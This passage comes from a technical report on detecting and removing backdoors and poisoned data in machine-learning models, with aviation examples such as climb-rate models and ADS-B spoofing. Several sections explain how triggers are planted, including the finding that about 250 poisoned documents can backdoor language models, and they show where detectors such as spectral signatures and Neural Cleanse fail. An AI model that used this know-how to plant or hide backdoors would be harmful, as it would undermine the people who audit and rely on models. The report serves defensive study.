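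Neither this construction nor the 2022 one that hides from inspectors changes the training data. Goldwasser and her co-authors thought that backdoors made by poisoning alone would probably not meet their strong definition of undetectability. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, has since proved a related limit for attackers who can act only through the labels of poisoned examples.

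If a model has learned to recognise a secret trigger from 10,000 labelled examples, a defender with the model's weights and as many labelled examples can run the same training and recover the rule behind the trigger. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would therefore also have been too hard for the attacker to train into the model. Kaneko tested this on four language models. With a simple secret rule, the attacked models recognised new triggers with 86 to 94 per cent accuracy, and the defenders recovered the rule with 85 to 93 per cent accuracy. With a cryptographic rule, both sides did no better than chance.

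The main difficulty for a defender is getting the examples. For a backdoor tied to one aircraft's registration mark, these examples would be flights on which the model is already known to have gone wrong, and there may be none before an incident. Kaneko's proof also concerns recovering a trigger, which is a different task from detecting that a model has one. It does not rule out that a poisoned model will pass every detector its owner runs.

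A buyer has some protection against a dishonest contractor who provides only computing power for training. Goldwasser and her co-authors suggest that the buyer supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the contractor ran the agreed program. Producing the proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The remedy does not solve the problem if the buyer also relies on the contractor to design the training method.

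### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare the defense in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* to washing your hands, which removes germs that you cannot see and does no harm if there are none. They credit the analogy to Or Zamir, who helped prove the 2022 theorem.

Their technique is easiest to see when the correct answer is a linear function of the inputs. For such a function,

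$$f(x) = f(x + r) - f(r)$$

for any *r*. Instead of asking the model about *x*, which an attacker may have rigged, the defender asks about *x + r* and *r* for a random *r* and subtracts. A backdoor that affects only rare inputs will seldom affect the random ones, and repeating the process with different values of *r* outvotes the occasional bad answer. The full method chooses the random inputs so that each looks like ordinary data, on which the model is usually right. The defender never has to open the model or decide whether it has a backdoor.

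A simpler precaution is to add a little noise to *x* and average the model's answers. This can fail against a backdoor because the attacker can also rig the model's answers for all the inputs near *x*.

The proofs require the correct answers to be close to a linear function, a polynomial or a function that a few simple patterns can describe, such as a shallow decision tree. Aircraft climb rates don't fit this requirement neatly, because the model's inputs include the airline and the aircraft type, and adding one aircraft type to another makes no sense.

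### What one alarm is worth

Most practical detectors look for statistical anomalies, and they sometimes flag sound data. Suppose one batch of position reports in 10,000 is compromised, and a check catches 99 per cent of compromised batches but also flags 1 per cent of sound ones. A flagged batch then has only about a 1 per cent chance of being compromised.

The reason is easier to see with a million batches:

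| | Compromised | Sound | Share compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| All batches | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by one check | 99 | 9,999 | 0.98% |
| Flagged by two independent checks | 98 | 100 | 49.5% |
| Flagged by three independent checks | 97 | 1 | 99% |

Sound batches are so common that 1 per cent of them far outnumber all the compromised ones. Each alarm multiplies the odds of compromise by 0.99 / 0.01 = 99. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to about 1 to 101 after one alarm and are roughly even after two.

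The starting figure of one compromised batch in 10,000 is invented, and the chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on it. If one batch in 100 were compromised, an alarm would have a 50 per cent chance of being real. If one in a million were, the chance would be about one in 10,000. An organisation that reports only its detector's 99 per cent catch rate leaves out how likely an alarm is to be real, which is what its staff most need to know when one goes off.

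Reducing false alarms does far more to make an alarm reliable than catching the last few bad batches. If the same check flagged only one sound batch in 10,000, a flagged batch would have about a 50 per cent chance of being bad. Raising the catch rate from 99 to 100 per cent would barely change that chance.

A signature check almost never fails by chance, so a failure is strong evidence that the file changed, the signature is damaged or someone used the wrong key. It is weaker evidence of an attack, because the check would also fail if a clerk opened the file and saved it in another format.

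### When two checks share a source

The jump from 1 to 50 per cent depends on the second check being independent of the first. The second check must still flag only 1 per cent of the sound batches that the first one flagged.

Suppose both checks compare recorded climb rates with rates calculated from the same wind forecast. When the forecast is wrong, both may flag sound data. If every false alarm comes from forecast errors, and those errors affect both checks in the same way, the second alarm adds no information and the chance that the data is compromised stays at about 1 per cent.

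Two alarms are much weaker evidence of compromise if the checks share even a small fraction of their false alarms. Suppose a tenth of the first check's 9,999 false alarms come from the forecast, and the second check repeats all of those. About 1,000 sound batches then trigger both alarms for this reason, and about 80 more do so by coincidence. The number of compromised batches with two alarms is still 98, so the chance that a batch with two alarms is compromised falls from 50 per cent to about 8 per cent.

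Checks that rely on the same source can also miss the same compromised data. If two checks each miss 1 in 100 compromised batches and their misses are independent, both will miss about 1 in 10,000. But if both trust the position that the aircraft's satellite receiver calculates, a fake signal that deceives the receiver can deceive both checks, and they could both miss as many as 1 in 100.

Koopman and colleagues found both good and bad combinations of error checks in aircraft data networks. ARINC 629, one such network standard, adds a parity bit to each 16-bit word, which catches any single-bit error, and a checksum to the whole message. An error escapes both checks only if it changes at least two bits in each of two words, so together they catch every error of up to three bits, while the checksum alone can miss some two-bit errors.

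ARINC 825, which is based on a network for cars, has a weakness that a second CRC only partly fixes. The sender inserts extra bits into the signal, and the receiver removes them before checking the message. Two corrupted bits can make the receiver remove the wrong bits, which shifts the data between the two errors and can produce an error that the CRC misses. Important messages carry a second CRC, but it is also calculated from the shifted data. In simulations, the second CRC reduced the number of missed errors, but some two-bit errors still passed every check.

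An operator can estimate how often two detectors raise false alarms together by running them on data it has good reason to trust. Measuring how often both miss bad data is harder because it requires many batches known to be bad.

### Proofs and a real data supply

A developer can verify some of the assumptions behind these proofs. Running the training program twice on the same data will show whether training is repeatable, and a reviewer can confirm that the scaling values come from one group of samples at a time. Other assumptions cannot be verified in advance, such as that a supplier's key will stay secret or that a mathematical problem will remain hard to solve.

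The limit on the number of false samples is the assumption most likely to fail in aviation. A limit of 14 is reasonable for an intruder who edits records by hand, but much less so for false satellite-navigation signals, because one transmitter can give false positions to every aircraft that flies past. EUROCONTROL receives about 167 position reports per flight, so 300 affected flights could leave as many as 50,000 false reports in the archive. A theorem that covers only up to 14 changes would offer no protection against that many.

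Developers could instead group the data by departure airport, so that a transmitter near one airport would mostly corrupt one model. But each model would then be trained only on traffic from one airport and would have to vote on flights from all the others.

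## Experiments on detecting poisoned training data

Most detectors of poisoned data have no mathematical guarantee, so researchers test them by experiment. Because the researchers poison the data themselves, they can count how many poisoned examples a detector finds and how many clean ones it flags by mistake.

### The usual experiment

The usual experiment starts with a public dataset of labelled images. Researchers add a small trigger pattern to some of the training images and change the labels on those images to a class of their choice. They train a model on the altered dataset, check that the backdoor works, and run the detector they are testing.

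Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, stamped a small square onto 600 of 50,000 handwritten digits and relabelled them all as 7. The resulting model read 99.86 per cent of digits with the square as a 7. It also read 98.86 per cent of ordinary digits correctly, against 98.62 per cent for a model trained on clean data, so a developer who tested only for accuracy on ordinary digits would have preferred the backdoored model.

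Published poisoning percentages are hard to compare because researchers calculate them from different totals. CIFAR-10 is a set of 50,000 small photographs, with 5,000 for each of ten labels. If researchers add 250 poisoned pictures to one label, they can report this as 5 per cent of that label or 0.5 per cent of the whole set. Experiments also differ in what the attacker controls. *Countering Backdoor Attacks in Image Recognition* (2024) separates attackers who can change only the training data from those who run the whole training process, and a detector that catches the first kind may miss the second.

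### Inspecting the data

An outlier test flags examples that differ greatly from the rest. For pictures, the test can use an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it. An autoencoder trained on clean pictures rebuilds an unfamiliar patch much less accurately than familiar content, so a large rebuilding error is a sign of tampering.

*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea to photographs of military vehicles, measuring the error separately for each slice of a picture. Its detector separated clean from poisoned pictures better than existing detectors, which did poorly on these photographs. However, an autoencoder processes only the picture, so it cannot detect that an ordinary photograph has the wrong label.

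*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018) presents a method for detecting poisoned examples from the model's representation of each picture, which is the list of numbers the network computes before it assigns a label. If an attacker adds a trigger to a picture of a plane and labels it as a bird, the trigger is the main clue to the false label, so the network learns to respond to it strongly. This response tends to separate the poisoned pictures from those of real birds.

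To find them, the developer trains a model on the suspect data and collects the representations of all pictures with one label. The developer subtracts their average, finds the direction in which they vary most, and gives each picture a score:

$$\tau_i = \big((R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v\big)^2$$

Here *R(x<sub>i</sub>)* is the representation of picture *i*, *R̄* is the average and *v* is the direction of greatest variation. The developer repeats this for every label, deletes the pictures with the highest scores and trains a new model on the rest.

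Tran and colleagues highlighted eight attacks that each used 250 poisoned pictures. The method missed ten or fewer in six of them and 57 in the worst case. It found so many partly because it deletes far more pictures than are poisoned. The developer guesses an upper limit for the number of poisoned pictures, then deletes one and a half times that number from each label. A guess of 250 means deleting 375 pictures from each of ten labels, or 3,750 in all, of which at least 3,500 are sound. The retrained models were about as accurate as the old ones, so the deletions did little harm on CIFAR-10. Deleting the highest-scoring records from a flight archive might do more harm, because they could be its only examples of a rare aircraft or an unusual approach.

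Tran and colleagues also proved that the method can separate the two groups if

$$\lVert \mu_D - \mu_W \rVert^2 \geq \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

where the left side is the squared distance between the average clean and average poisoned representation, *σ*² is a limit on how much each group varies in any direction, and *ε* is the poisoned share. When 5 per cent of the examples are poisoned, the averages have to be about 11*σ* apart. For 2,000 false climb rates among EUROCONTROL's 400 million samples, the required distance is about 1,100*σ*. If the developer instead examined the 40,000 samples for one aircraft type at one airport, and all 2,000 false ones were there, it would be 11*σ* again. The method may still work at shorter distances, but the formula is a good argument for checking an archive in small groups.

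A later paper, *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), tested spectral signatures on 100 poisoned pictures hidden in one category. The detector was told which category to search and could flag 135 pictures, but in most trials it found none of the poisoned ones. Picking 135 at random would have caught about 15. The method relies on poisoned and sound pictures having different representations, and in this test the representations were very similar.

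### Inspecting the trained model

A company that buys a model may never see its training data. Neural Cleanse, a method published in 2019, searches the model itself for a trigger. It relies on the fact that a small pattern is enough to make a backdoored model give any picture the attacker's label.

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) describes a procedure for finding a backdoor's trigger. For each label, a program searches for the smallest change that makes the model give that label to pictures of everything else. If one of these changes is much smaller than the others, it is probably the trigger.

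To measure "much smaller", the program calculates an anomaly index. Suppose a model has ten labels, and the smallest changes for each cover 20, 85, 90, 95, 100, 100, 105, 110, 115 and 120 pixels. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 10. The program multiplies this distance by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation, and gets about 14.8. The change of 20 pixels is 80 below the median, so its index is 80 / 14.8, or about 5.4, which is above the usual threshold of 2.

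According to the 2022 evaluation, a model with an index above 2 is more than 95 per cent likely to have a backdoor. This doesn't follow from the statistics. If the sizes for a clean model follow a bell curve, each label has about a 2.3 per cent chance of falling that far below the median. With ten independent labels, about one clean model in five would have at least one such label. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) had already reported that the threshold of 2 sometimes produced very high false-alarm rates. With false alarms capped at 10 per cent, the detection rate was zero in 9 of the paper's 36 attack settings.

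A model can also have a shortcut that nobody planted. In *Pick your Poison* (2023), Neural Cleanse reconstructed a near-perfect "trigger" for the label "airplane", which the researchers had not poisoned. The pattern looked like an airplane.

### Inspecting inputs in use

STRIP, one of the tests EASA mentions, runs while the model is in service. It blends each incoming picture with other pictures and checks whether the model's answer changes. The answer usually changes if the picture is clean, but if it contains a trigger, the model tends to give the attacker's label for every blend.

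Gao and colleagues measure this with entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty in bits. The program makes *N* blended copies of the input, calculates the entropy of the model's answer for each and takes the average:

$$H = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_{n,i}\,\log_2 y_{n,i}\right)$$

where *M* is the number of labels and *y<sub>n,i</sub>* is the probability that the model gives to label *i* for copy *n*. An answer split evenly between two labels has an entropy of 1 bit, and a completely certain answer has an entropy of zero.

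Suppose someone shows the backdoored digit model an 8, first without the square and then with it, and STRIP blends each with four other digits. The probabilities here are invented:

| Blended with | Answer for the clean 8 | Entropy | Answer for the 8 with the square | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (99%), 8 (1%) | 0.08 | 7 (99.9%), 8 (0.1%) | 0.01 |
| 3 | 8 (90%), 3 (10%) | 0.47 | 7 (99.9%), 8 (0.1%) | 0.01 |
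| 0 | 0 (99%), 8 (1%) | 0.08 | 7 (99.9%), 8 (0.1%) | 0.01 |
| 7 | 8 (98%), 7 (2%) | 0.14 | 7 (99.9%), 8 (0.1%) | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0.19 | | 0.01 |

The developer sets the threshold using clean pictures only. For this model, 1 per cent of clean digits should score below 0.026, so STRIP would pass the clean 8 and flag the one with the square.

The formula measures the model's uncertainty about each copy, which differs slightly from how much its prediction changes between copies. The model classifies the four copies of the clean 8 as 5, 8, 0 and 8, but the predictions made with high confidence add little entropy. If the model made four different predictions with complete confidence, the score would be zero and STRIP would flag a clean image.

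Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered inputs for each trigger. With the threshold set for 1 per cent false alarms, STRIP missed 1.85 per cent of the digits with the square trigger, although the paper's summary gives an overall miss rate below 1 per cent. It missed none of the triggered colour photographs or traffic signs, but with 2,000 trials the true miss rate could still be about 0.15 per cent. For the traffic-sign model, processing ten blended copies took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the original prediction.

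A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would be a serious problem on a flight deck. At that rate, a landing camera that takes ten pictures a second would set off a false alarm every ten seconds on average. The system could wait for several alarms in a row, but successive frames look so alike that their false alarms would probably come in runs.

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP may miss a backdoor that works only on certain kinds of image. This matters in aviation because an attacker may want to target a single airport or aircraft type. Blending also has no direct equivalent for the climb-rate model, because its inputs include the aircraft type, which can't be blended. For text, the researchers suggest replacing words at random. A similar check for a flight might keep the registration mark, vary the other inputs at random and test whether the predicted climb rate changes.

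### Blind tests of backdoor detectors

Researchers often test a new detector on models they poisoned themselves, and can unintentionally tune it to those models. TrojAI, a programme that the US intelligence research agency IARPA started in 2020, reduced this problem. Its evaluators prepared clean and backdoored models and ran the competing teams' detectors on models that the teams could not see. By 2024 the programme had developed more than 16 challenges, according to *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024).

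*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report, by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), compares two main approaches to detecting backdoors. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the tester has a set of reference models. It was much less effective on large models, where the traces of a backdoor are too faint to stand out. Trigger inversion, the approach that Neural Cleanse uses, needs far more computing power but was arguably the most successful, especially on larger models.

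Detectors did not transfer well between kinds of AI. A technique that worked on images often failed on language, and adapting it took the teams substantial work. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible inputs to search and a trigger can be an abstract idea instead of a fixed phrase.

The programme also found many shortcuts that no attacker had planted, which the report calls natural Trojans. For example, a model trained on pictures of cows in fields may learn to associate cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts too, so an airline would have reason to reject the model whether or not the shortcut was planted. But a detector's alarm would be poor evidence that somebody had tampered with the data.

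TrojAI left out methods that search the training data for poisoned examples, because many organisations buy models without seeing the data. Its findings are therefore most relevant to companies that build on someone else's network, as a landing-guidance developer might. EUROCONTROL has its own archive, so it could use both kinds of detector.

### How many poisoned examples are enough?

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether larger training sets make language models safer from poisoning. Researchers had usually described poisoning by the share of the data that an attacker controls, which implies that the attacker must poison more data as the training set grows. The team came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute.

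"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights each. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. With 250 documents, this backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models had read more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the training text. With 100 documents, the attack failed.

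The team found the same pattern when they fine-tuned finished models, training them further on a smaller set of examples. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

The study did not test whether the backdoors survive realistic versions of the safety training that companies give a model before release, or whether more complicated behaviour needs more documents. Souly and colleagues tested further training on clean data as a remedy. They also suggested filtering the data before training and searching the finished model for backdoors, but did not measure how often either method would have detected the poisoning from the 250 documents.

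Results vary for other kinds of model. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that attacks on models that process program code always succeeded when 1 per cent of the data was poisoned. Liezenga and colleagues had to poison a substantial part of their military pictures, and they question whether the attack is practical. These findings may be compatible with those of Souly and colleagues, because a large share of a small collection can be a small number of pictures.

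The study undermines the assumption that a data set of 400 million samples is protected by its size alone. However, the finding that 250 false records can plant a backdoor is for language models, and nobody has shown that it applies to the climb-rate model, which has ten inputs and predicts a number.

### Experiments with aviation data

Few researchers seem to have published poisoning experiments on aviation data. A search of research preprints found a detailed experiment on engine maintenance but none on aerial images or ADS-B tracks, though it could easily have missed work that uses different terms.

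Mitra, Nipu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics*, studied federated learning among airlines, which lets them train a shared model without showing one another their engine data. Each airline trains the model on its own engine data and sends only the changes in the weights to a central server, which averages them and sends the new model back.

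The experiment used C-MAPSS, a public NASA data set of simulated turbofan engines that run until they fail. Each of four imaginary airlines had 50 of these engines. The model used readings from 17 sensors over 30 flight cycles to estimate how many cycles an engine had left, and gave a warning if the estimate was 30 or fewer.

One airline, acting as the attacker, added an abnormal temperature reading to 30 per cent of its own samples and labelled those engines healthy. If each airline held a quarter of the samples, the altered samples made up about 7.5 per cent of the total. The shared model then classified 94.9 per cent of failing engines as healthy when the abnormal reading was present.

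The model was about as accurate as before on ordinary engine data. Mitra and colleagues call its accuracy statistically unchanged, but their significance test is weak support for this. They ran each setting five times, and with five pairs of results the test cannot give a *p*-value below 0.0625, so it could not have reached the customary 0.05 level however much the accuracy had changed. The difference was within the normal variation between runs, which is better evidence.

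The server ran no backdoor detector, so the experiment gives no detection rate. The researchers instead compared ways of combining the airlines' updates. The most effective, called Krum, measures how far each update is from the others and uses only the one closest to its neighbours. This cut the attack's success by a factor of about ten, but the server ignores what the other airlines learned in that round. The published guarantee for Krum requires at least five participants when one is dishonest, so it does not cover this experiment, which had four airlines. The researchers repeated the experiment with six airlines and reported the same conclusions.

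When two of the four airlines sabotaged the model, Krum still worked. Two other common methods, taking the median of each weight change and averaging after dropping the extremes, failed completely. Letting each airline keep its own final layers gave no protection, because the poison affected the layers they shared. Combining private layers with Krum reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.8 per cent but made the model slightly less accurate.

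These engines are simulated, and Mitra and colleagues have not checked whether a real engine could produce the abnormal reading they used. An attacker would also need that reading to appear in the live data of an engine close to failure. Mitra and colleagues identify two other 2026 studies that used the same engine data, each of which tested one new defence against one kind of attack.

### Repairing a poisoned model

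The most direct repair is to delete the suspect examples and retrain the model from scratch. In Tran and colleagues' worst case, the new training set still contained 57 of the 250 poisoned pictures, but the share of triggered pictures that the model mislabelled fell from 74.2 to 2.0 per cent, close to the 1.2 per cent for a model trained only on clean data. Deleting most of the poisoned examples may therefore be enough, which is consistent with Souly and colleagues' attack failing when it used 100 documents.

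A developer who has a clean copy of the data from before the attack can retrain on it without finding the poisoned examples. Retraining should count as successful if the new model gives the attacker's label to triggered pictures no more often than a model trained only on clean data does. That rate is not always zero, and was 8 per cent for one of Tran and colleagues' triggers.

Further training on clean data is cheaper but less reliable. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, then continued training on clean text for at least 1,700 steps. The backdoor weakened slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training. TrojAI's teams also tried to repair models directly and could reduce the threat. However, Reese and colleagues say that no one has solved how to remove it completely without harming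 normal performance, and they warn that a defender cannot be certain a repaired model is clean.

Machine unlearning is meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples, usually with less computation than retraining. The developer has to specify those examples, so any poison the detector missed stays in the model. Even with a complete list, an approximate method can leave some of the poison's effect because it starts from the poisoned weights. The developer can measure what remains only by testing the model with the trigger, which may be unknown after a real attack.

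### From public data sets to a flight archive

Laboratory experiments are useful for showing that an attack is possible and for comparing detectors under equal conditions. A detector's failures are often more informative than its successes. If it misses a simple attack on a well-known data set, an airline has little reason to trust it with flight data, whereas a 99 per cent detection rate applies only to the attacks tested. Detectors generally do worse against attackers who know how they work.

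The choice of data also limits how far the results apply to aviation. Image classification is the most studied target because public data sets make experiments easy to repeat, according to *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025). CIFAR-10, one such data set, has 5,000 training pictures for each label, and anyone can see whether a picture shows a bird. A flight archive may have millions of records for one aircraft type and a few hundred for another, and nobody can tell whether a recorded climb rate is true just by looking at it.

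A developer can narrow this gap by running the experiment on a copy of its own archive. EUROCONTROL, for example, could add 300 ft/min to 2,000 climb rates for one aircraft type at one airport, run its usual checks and see whether they find the change. Repeating this for 100 combinations of type and airport would give a detection rate for that kind of falsification. The false-alarm rate would be harder to measure, because some of the unaltered records that the checks flagged might already have been false.

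## Experiments on detecting false or corrupted operational data

A check on live data must finish within seconds, while a developer can spend months searching a training archive. But live data can be compared with more information, because an air traffic provider can check whether an aircraft's reported position is physically possible and agrees with its earlier reports and other sensors.

A simple plausibility check can detect some false positions, but smaller errors need a statistical test. PNT Labs' *GNSS Spoofing Detection in Aviation using ADS-B Data* (2026) describes flights that received fake satellite-navigation signals and reported speeds as low as 60 knots at cruise altitude, far too slow for an airliner to stay in the air.

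### Comparing a report with a prediction

A tracking program can predict an aircraft's position from its last known position, speed and heading. The gap between the reported and predicted positions is called the innovation. Some gap is normal, so the innovation test divides the squared gap by its expected variance:

$$d^2 = \nu^{\mathsf{T}} S^{-1} \nu$$

where *ν* is the innovation and *S* is its covariance matrix, which describes how much it normally varies in each direction. If the east–west and north–south errors are independent and each has a standard deviation of 100 m, this becomes

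$$d^2 = \frac{e_x^2 + e_y^2}{100^2}$$

If the errors also follow a bell curve, a sound report scores above a threshold *T* with probability e<sup>−*T*/2</sup>. A threshold of 13.8 therefore gives a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of sound reports. A report 600 m from the predicted position scores 36 and sets off the alarm, while one 150 m away scores 2.25 and passes.

The threshold corresponds to a gap of about 372 m. An error of 150 m scores only 2.25, and lowering the threshold far enough to catch it would make the test useless, because about a third of valid reports score higher than that. Even a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is high, because aircraft broadcast their positions about twice a second, so each aircraft would cause a false alarm roughly every eight minutes.

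A cumulative-sum test can catch a small error that persists. For each direction, the program keeps a running total:

$$C_n = \max(0,\; C_{n-1} + z_n - k)$$

Here *z<sub>n</sub>* is the latest error in standard deviations and *k* is an allowance for ordinary noise. Suppose *k* is 0.75 and the alarm goes off when the total passes 5. Errors in sound data average zero, so subtracting *k* keeps bringing the total back down. A constant eastward error of 150 m, or 1.5 standard deviations, adds 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75 with each report, and the total reaches 5.25 on the seventh. With random noise, the alarm may come a little earlier or later. If successive errors are independent, four such totals (north, south, east and west) produce about one false alarm in 2,300 reports, fewer than the innovation test produces.

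The cumulative sum also detects a slowly growing error sooner. If an attacker moves the reported position by another metre with every report, the innovation test raises its alarm after about 372 reports and the cumulative sum after about 107, ignoring noise. However, an attacker who stops increasing the error at 70 m stays within the allowance and could keep reporting the false position indefinitely.

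Both tests need a prediction that the attacker cannot influence. A Kalman filter, the standard tracking program, corrects its prediction after every report. If it uses only ADS-B data, its prediction soon absorbs a constant false offset and the innovation returns to normal. A prediction based on radar or on the aircraft's inertial sensors, which measure its motion without outside signals, avoids this weakness.

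### A trial on recorded flights

Park, Lee and Son (2026), in *Track-Consistency-Based GNSS RFI Monitoring Using Crowdsourced ADS-B Sensor Networks*, applied track checks to 607 million reports from north-east Asia, collected by OpenSky, a network of volunteers who run ADS-B receivers. A Kalman filter first picked out reports that implied a speed above 650 metres per second, more than twice an airliner's cruising speed.

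Most of these apparent jumps came from the volunteers' receivers, which have imperfect clocks. If a receiver stamps a message with the wrong time, an aircraft can seem to cover a normal distance impossibly fast. For each suspect report, the program therefore drew a smooth curve through neighbouring reports from the same aircraft, measured how far the suspect position lay from the curve, and then checked its distance from the previous report.

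While an official notice warned pilots of unreliable GPS around Incheon in South Korea, the speed test flagged 54,309 reports. The curve test ruled out 50,510 of them and the distance test another 734, which left 3,065. Park and colleagues grouped these by place and time and found 250 clusters involving several aircraft. They found none in the four weeks before the notice, whereas an earlier method without the extra checks found more clusters before the notice than during it.

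ADS-B messages also include codes for how accurate and reliable the position should be. More than 99 per cent of the 3,065 anomalous reports had codes that met the usual minimum. A receiver that accepts fake signals can calculate a precise but false position, so a good code is weak evidence that the position is right.

The notice is only a rough guide to when interference occurred. Nobody knows which reports were false, so the trial gives neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. The method would also miss a slow drift, because it starts by looking for sudden jumps.

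### Locating the transmitter

Multilateration finds an aircraft's position without using the position in its message. Several receivers record when the same message arrives, and a program calculates where the transmitter must be. The program doesn't know when the aircraft sent the message, so it works with differences:

$$\lVert p - s_1 \rVert - \lVert p - s_2 \rVert = c\,(t_1 - t_2)$$

where *p* is the transmitter's position, *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> are the receivers' positions, *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> are the arrival times and *c* is the speed of light.

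Suppose an aircraft reports that it is halfway between two receivers 60 km apart. Its message should reach both at the same moment. If it reaches the western one 40 microseconds earlier, the transmitter is 12 km closer to that receiver, because radio waves travel about 300 m per microsecond. If the aircraft is on the line between the receivers, it is 6 km west of its reported position. If it could be off that line, many positions fit the same time difference, so the program needs more receivers, usually three in total for a position on a map and four if it must also find the altitude.

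Multilateration can expose false position messages by using signal arrival times to locate the transmitter. It can trace messages from a nonexistent aircraft to a transmitter on the ground, and it can find the true position of a real aircraft that is broadcasting a false one because its navigation receiver has accepted imitated signals. It can't show why the reported position is wrong, because a faulty receiver on board could produce the same mismatch.

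Coverage is the main limitation, because enough receivers must pick up the same message and the signal travels roughly in a straight line. A ground antenna can receive signals from an airliner at 33,000 ft from about 410 km away, but from one at 1,000 ft only within about 70 km, or less if mountains block the signal. Ground networks therefore have gaps over oceans and near remote airports. Accuracy also drops if all the receivers lie in the same direction from the aircraft, because a small clock error then produces a large position error.

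Satellites fill some of these gaps. Aireon, a US company, has ADS-B receivers on 66 satellites and calculates an aircraft's position when several of them receive the same message. It flags a reported position more than three nautical miles (5.6 km) from the calculated one. That threshold is about 15 times the discrepancy that triggered the innovation test in the earlier example, so the flag is better suited to detecting large displacements than small ones.

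PNT Labs, the testing arm of the Australian company FrontierSI, examined three recorded flights using data from Aireon. One aircraft over Myanmar reported a position more than 3,000 miles away, in airspace managed from Melbourne. Another, near Townsville in Australia, reported false positions for 15 seconds and then for 30. The third appeared to be lined up with the wrong parallel runway while landing at Lima. (Parallel runways are normally much less than three nautical miles apart, so it is unclear why that shift set off the flag.)

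These cases show that the method can work on real flights. However, PNT Labs chose them from events that Aireon had detected, so they do not show how many events the method misses. The paper also gives no false-alarm rate, and Aireon has a commercial interest in the results.

A single receiver can do a cruder check by comparing signal strength with the reported position. An aircraft's signal should weaken as it flies away, but the signal from a fixed transmitter on the ground would not. Habler and Shabtai (2017), in *Using LSTM Encoder-Decoder Algorithm for Detecting Anomalous ADS-B Messages*, point out that an attacker using a drone would be much harder to find by signal analysis.

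### Learned detectors of false ADS-B messages

Learned detectors look for unusual patterns in the messages themselves, so they need no extra receivers. Habler and Shabtai trained an autoencoder to reconstruct groups of 15 consecutive messages from ordinary flights between fixed pairs of airports. The autoencoder used LSTM, a design that processes a sequence one step at a time and carries information forward. They treated a large reconstruction error as a sign of a false message.

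To test a detector, Habler and Shabtai used 417 recorded flights on six routes and falsified 70 messages in each test flight. The detector responded almost immediately when they added random noise or substituted part of another route. When they changed the reported altitude by another 400 ft with each message, the first alarm came after 26 to 37 messages on average. By then, the reported altitude was wrong by about 10,600 to 15,000 ft.

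Habler and Shabtai report that their method detected every attack, meaning that it flagged at least one group of messages each time. In the altitude attacks, it flagged only 37 to 65 per cent of the groups that contained false messages. It also flagged about 5 per cent of sound groups, as expected, because they set the threshold so that 95 per cent of sound training groups fell below it.

They reduced the false-alarm rate to between 0.05 and 1.3 per cent, depending on the route, by requiring 15 flagged groups in a row. The detector still found every attack, but they do not report how much longer it took. If each group starts one message after the previous one, the rule delays detection by at least 14 messages, during which the altitude error would grow by another 5,600 ft.

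An autoencoder trained on single flights cannot check whether two reported tracks are consistent with each other. It could miss a nonexistent aircraft that follows an ordinary route but passes impossibly close to real traffic. *VizADS-B* (2019) addresses this by drawing the messages from all nearby aircraft as a series of images and searching the series for anomalies.

*New Machine Learning Approaches for Intrusion Detection in ADS-B* tested two newer designs on recorded OpenSky flights: a transformer, which compares every message in a sequence with every other, and xLSTM, an extended form of LSTM with more memory. The researchers first trained both to predict the next message in ordinary flights, then trained them further on labelled examples of attacks. They simulated the attacks by adding 82 ft to the altitude, 1.9 knots to the speed or one degree to the heading with each message.

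The xLSTM detector detected 99.0 per cent of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1.2 per cent of sound data. The researchers then tested it on an attack it had not been trained on, in which an aircraft appeared to stand still in the air. Its detection rate fell to 91.2 per cent, and its false alarm rate tripled to 3.6 per cent. The transformer detected only 84.2 per cent of these attacks.

The paper gives a delay of 7.26 seconds for the xLSTM detector and 2.1 seconds for the transformer, but these figures include only computing time. The detectors process 50 messages at once, and the data contain one every ten seconds, so a full sequence covers about eight minutes. The attacks change the data gradually, and by the fiftieth message the altitude is wrong by 4,100 ft, the speed by 95 knots or the heading by 50 degrees.

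The researchers also compare their results with earlier detectors using the F1 score, which combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that are real. For false speeds, xLSTM scored 0.989, while earlier detectors scored 0.886 to 0.94. Part of the difference may come from the test data, because the studies did not all use the same flights and attacks.

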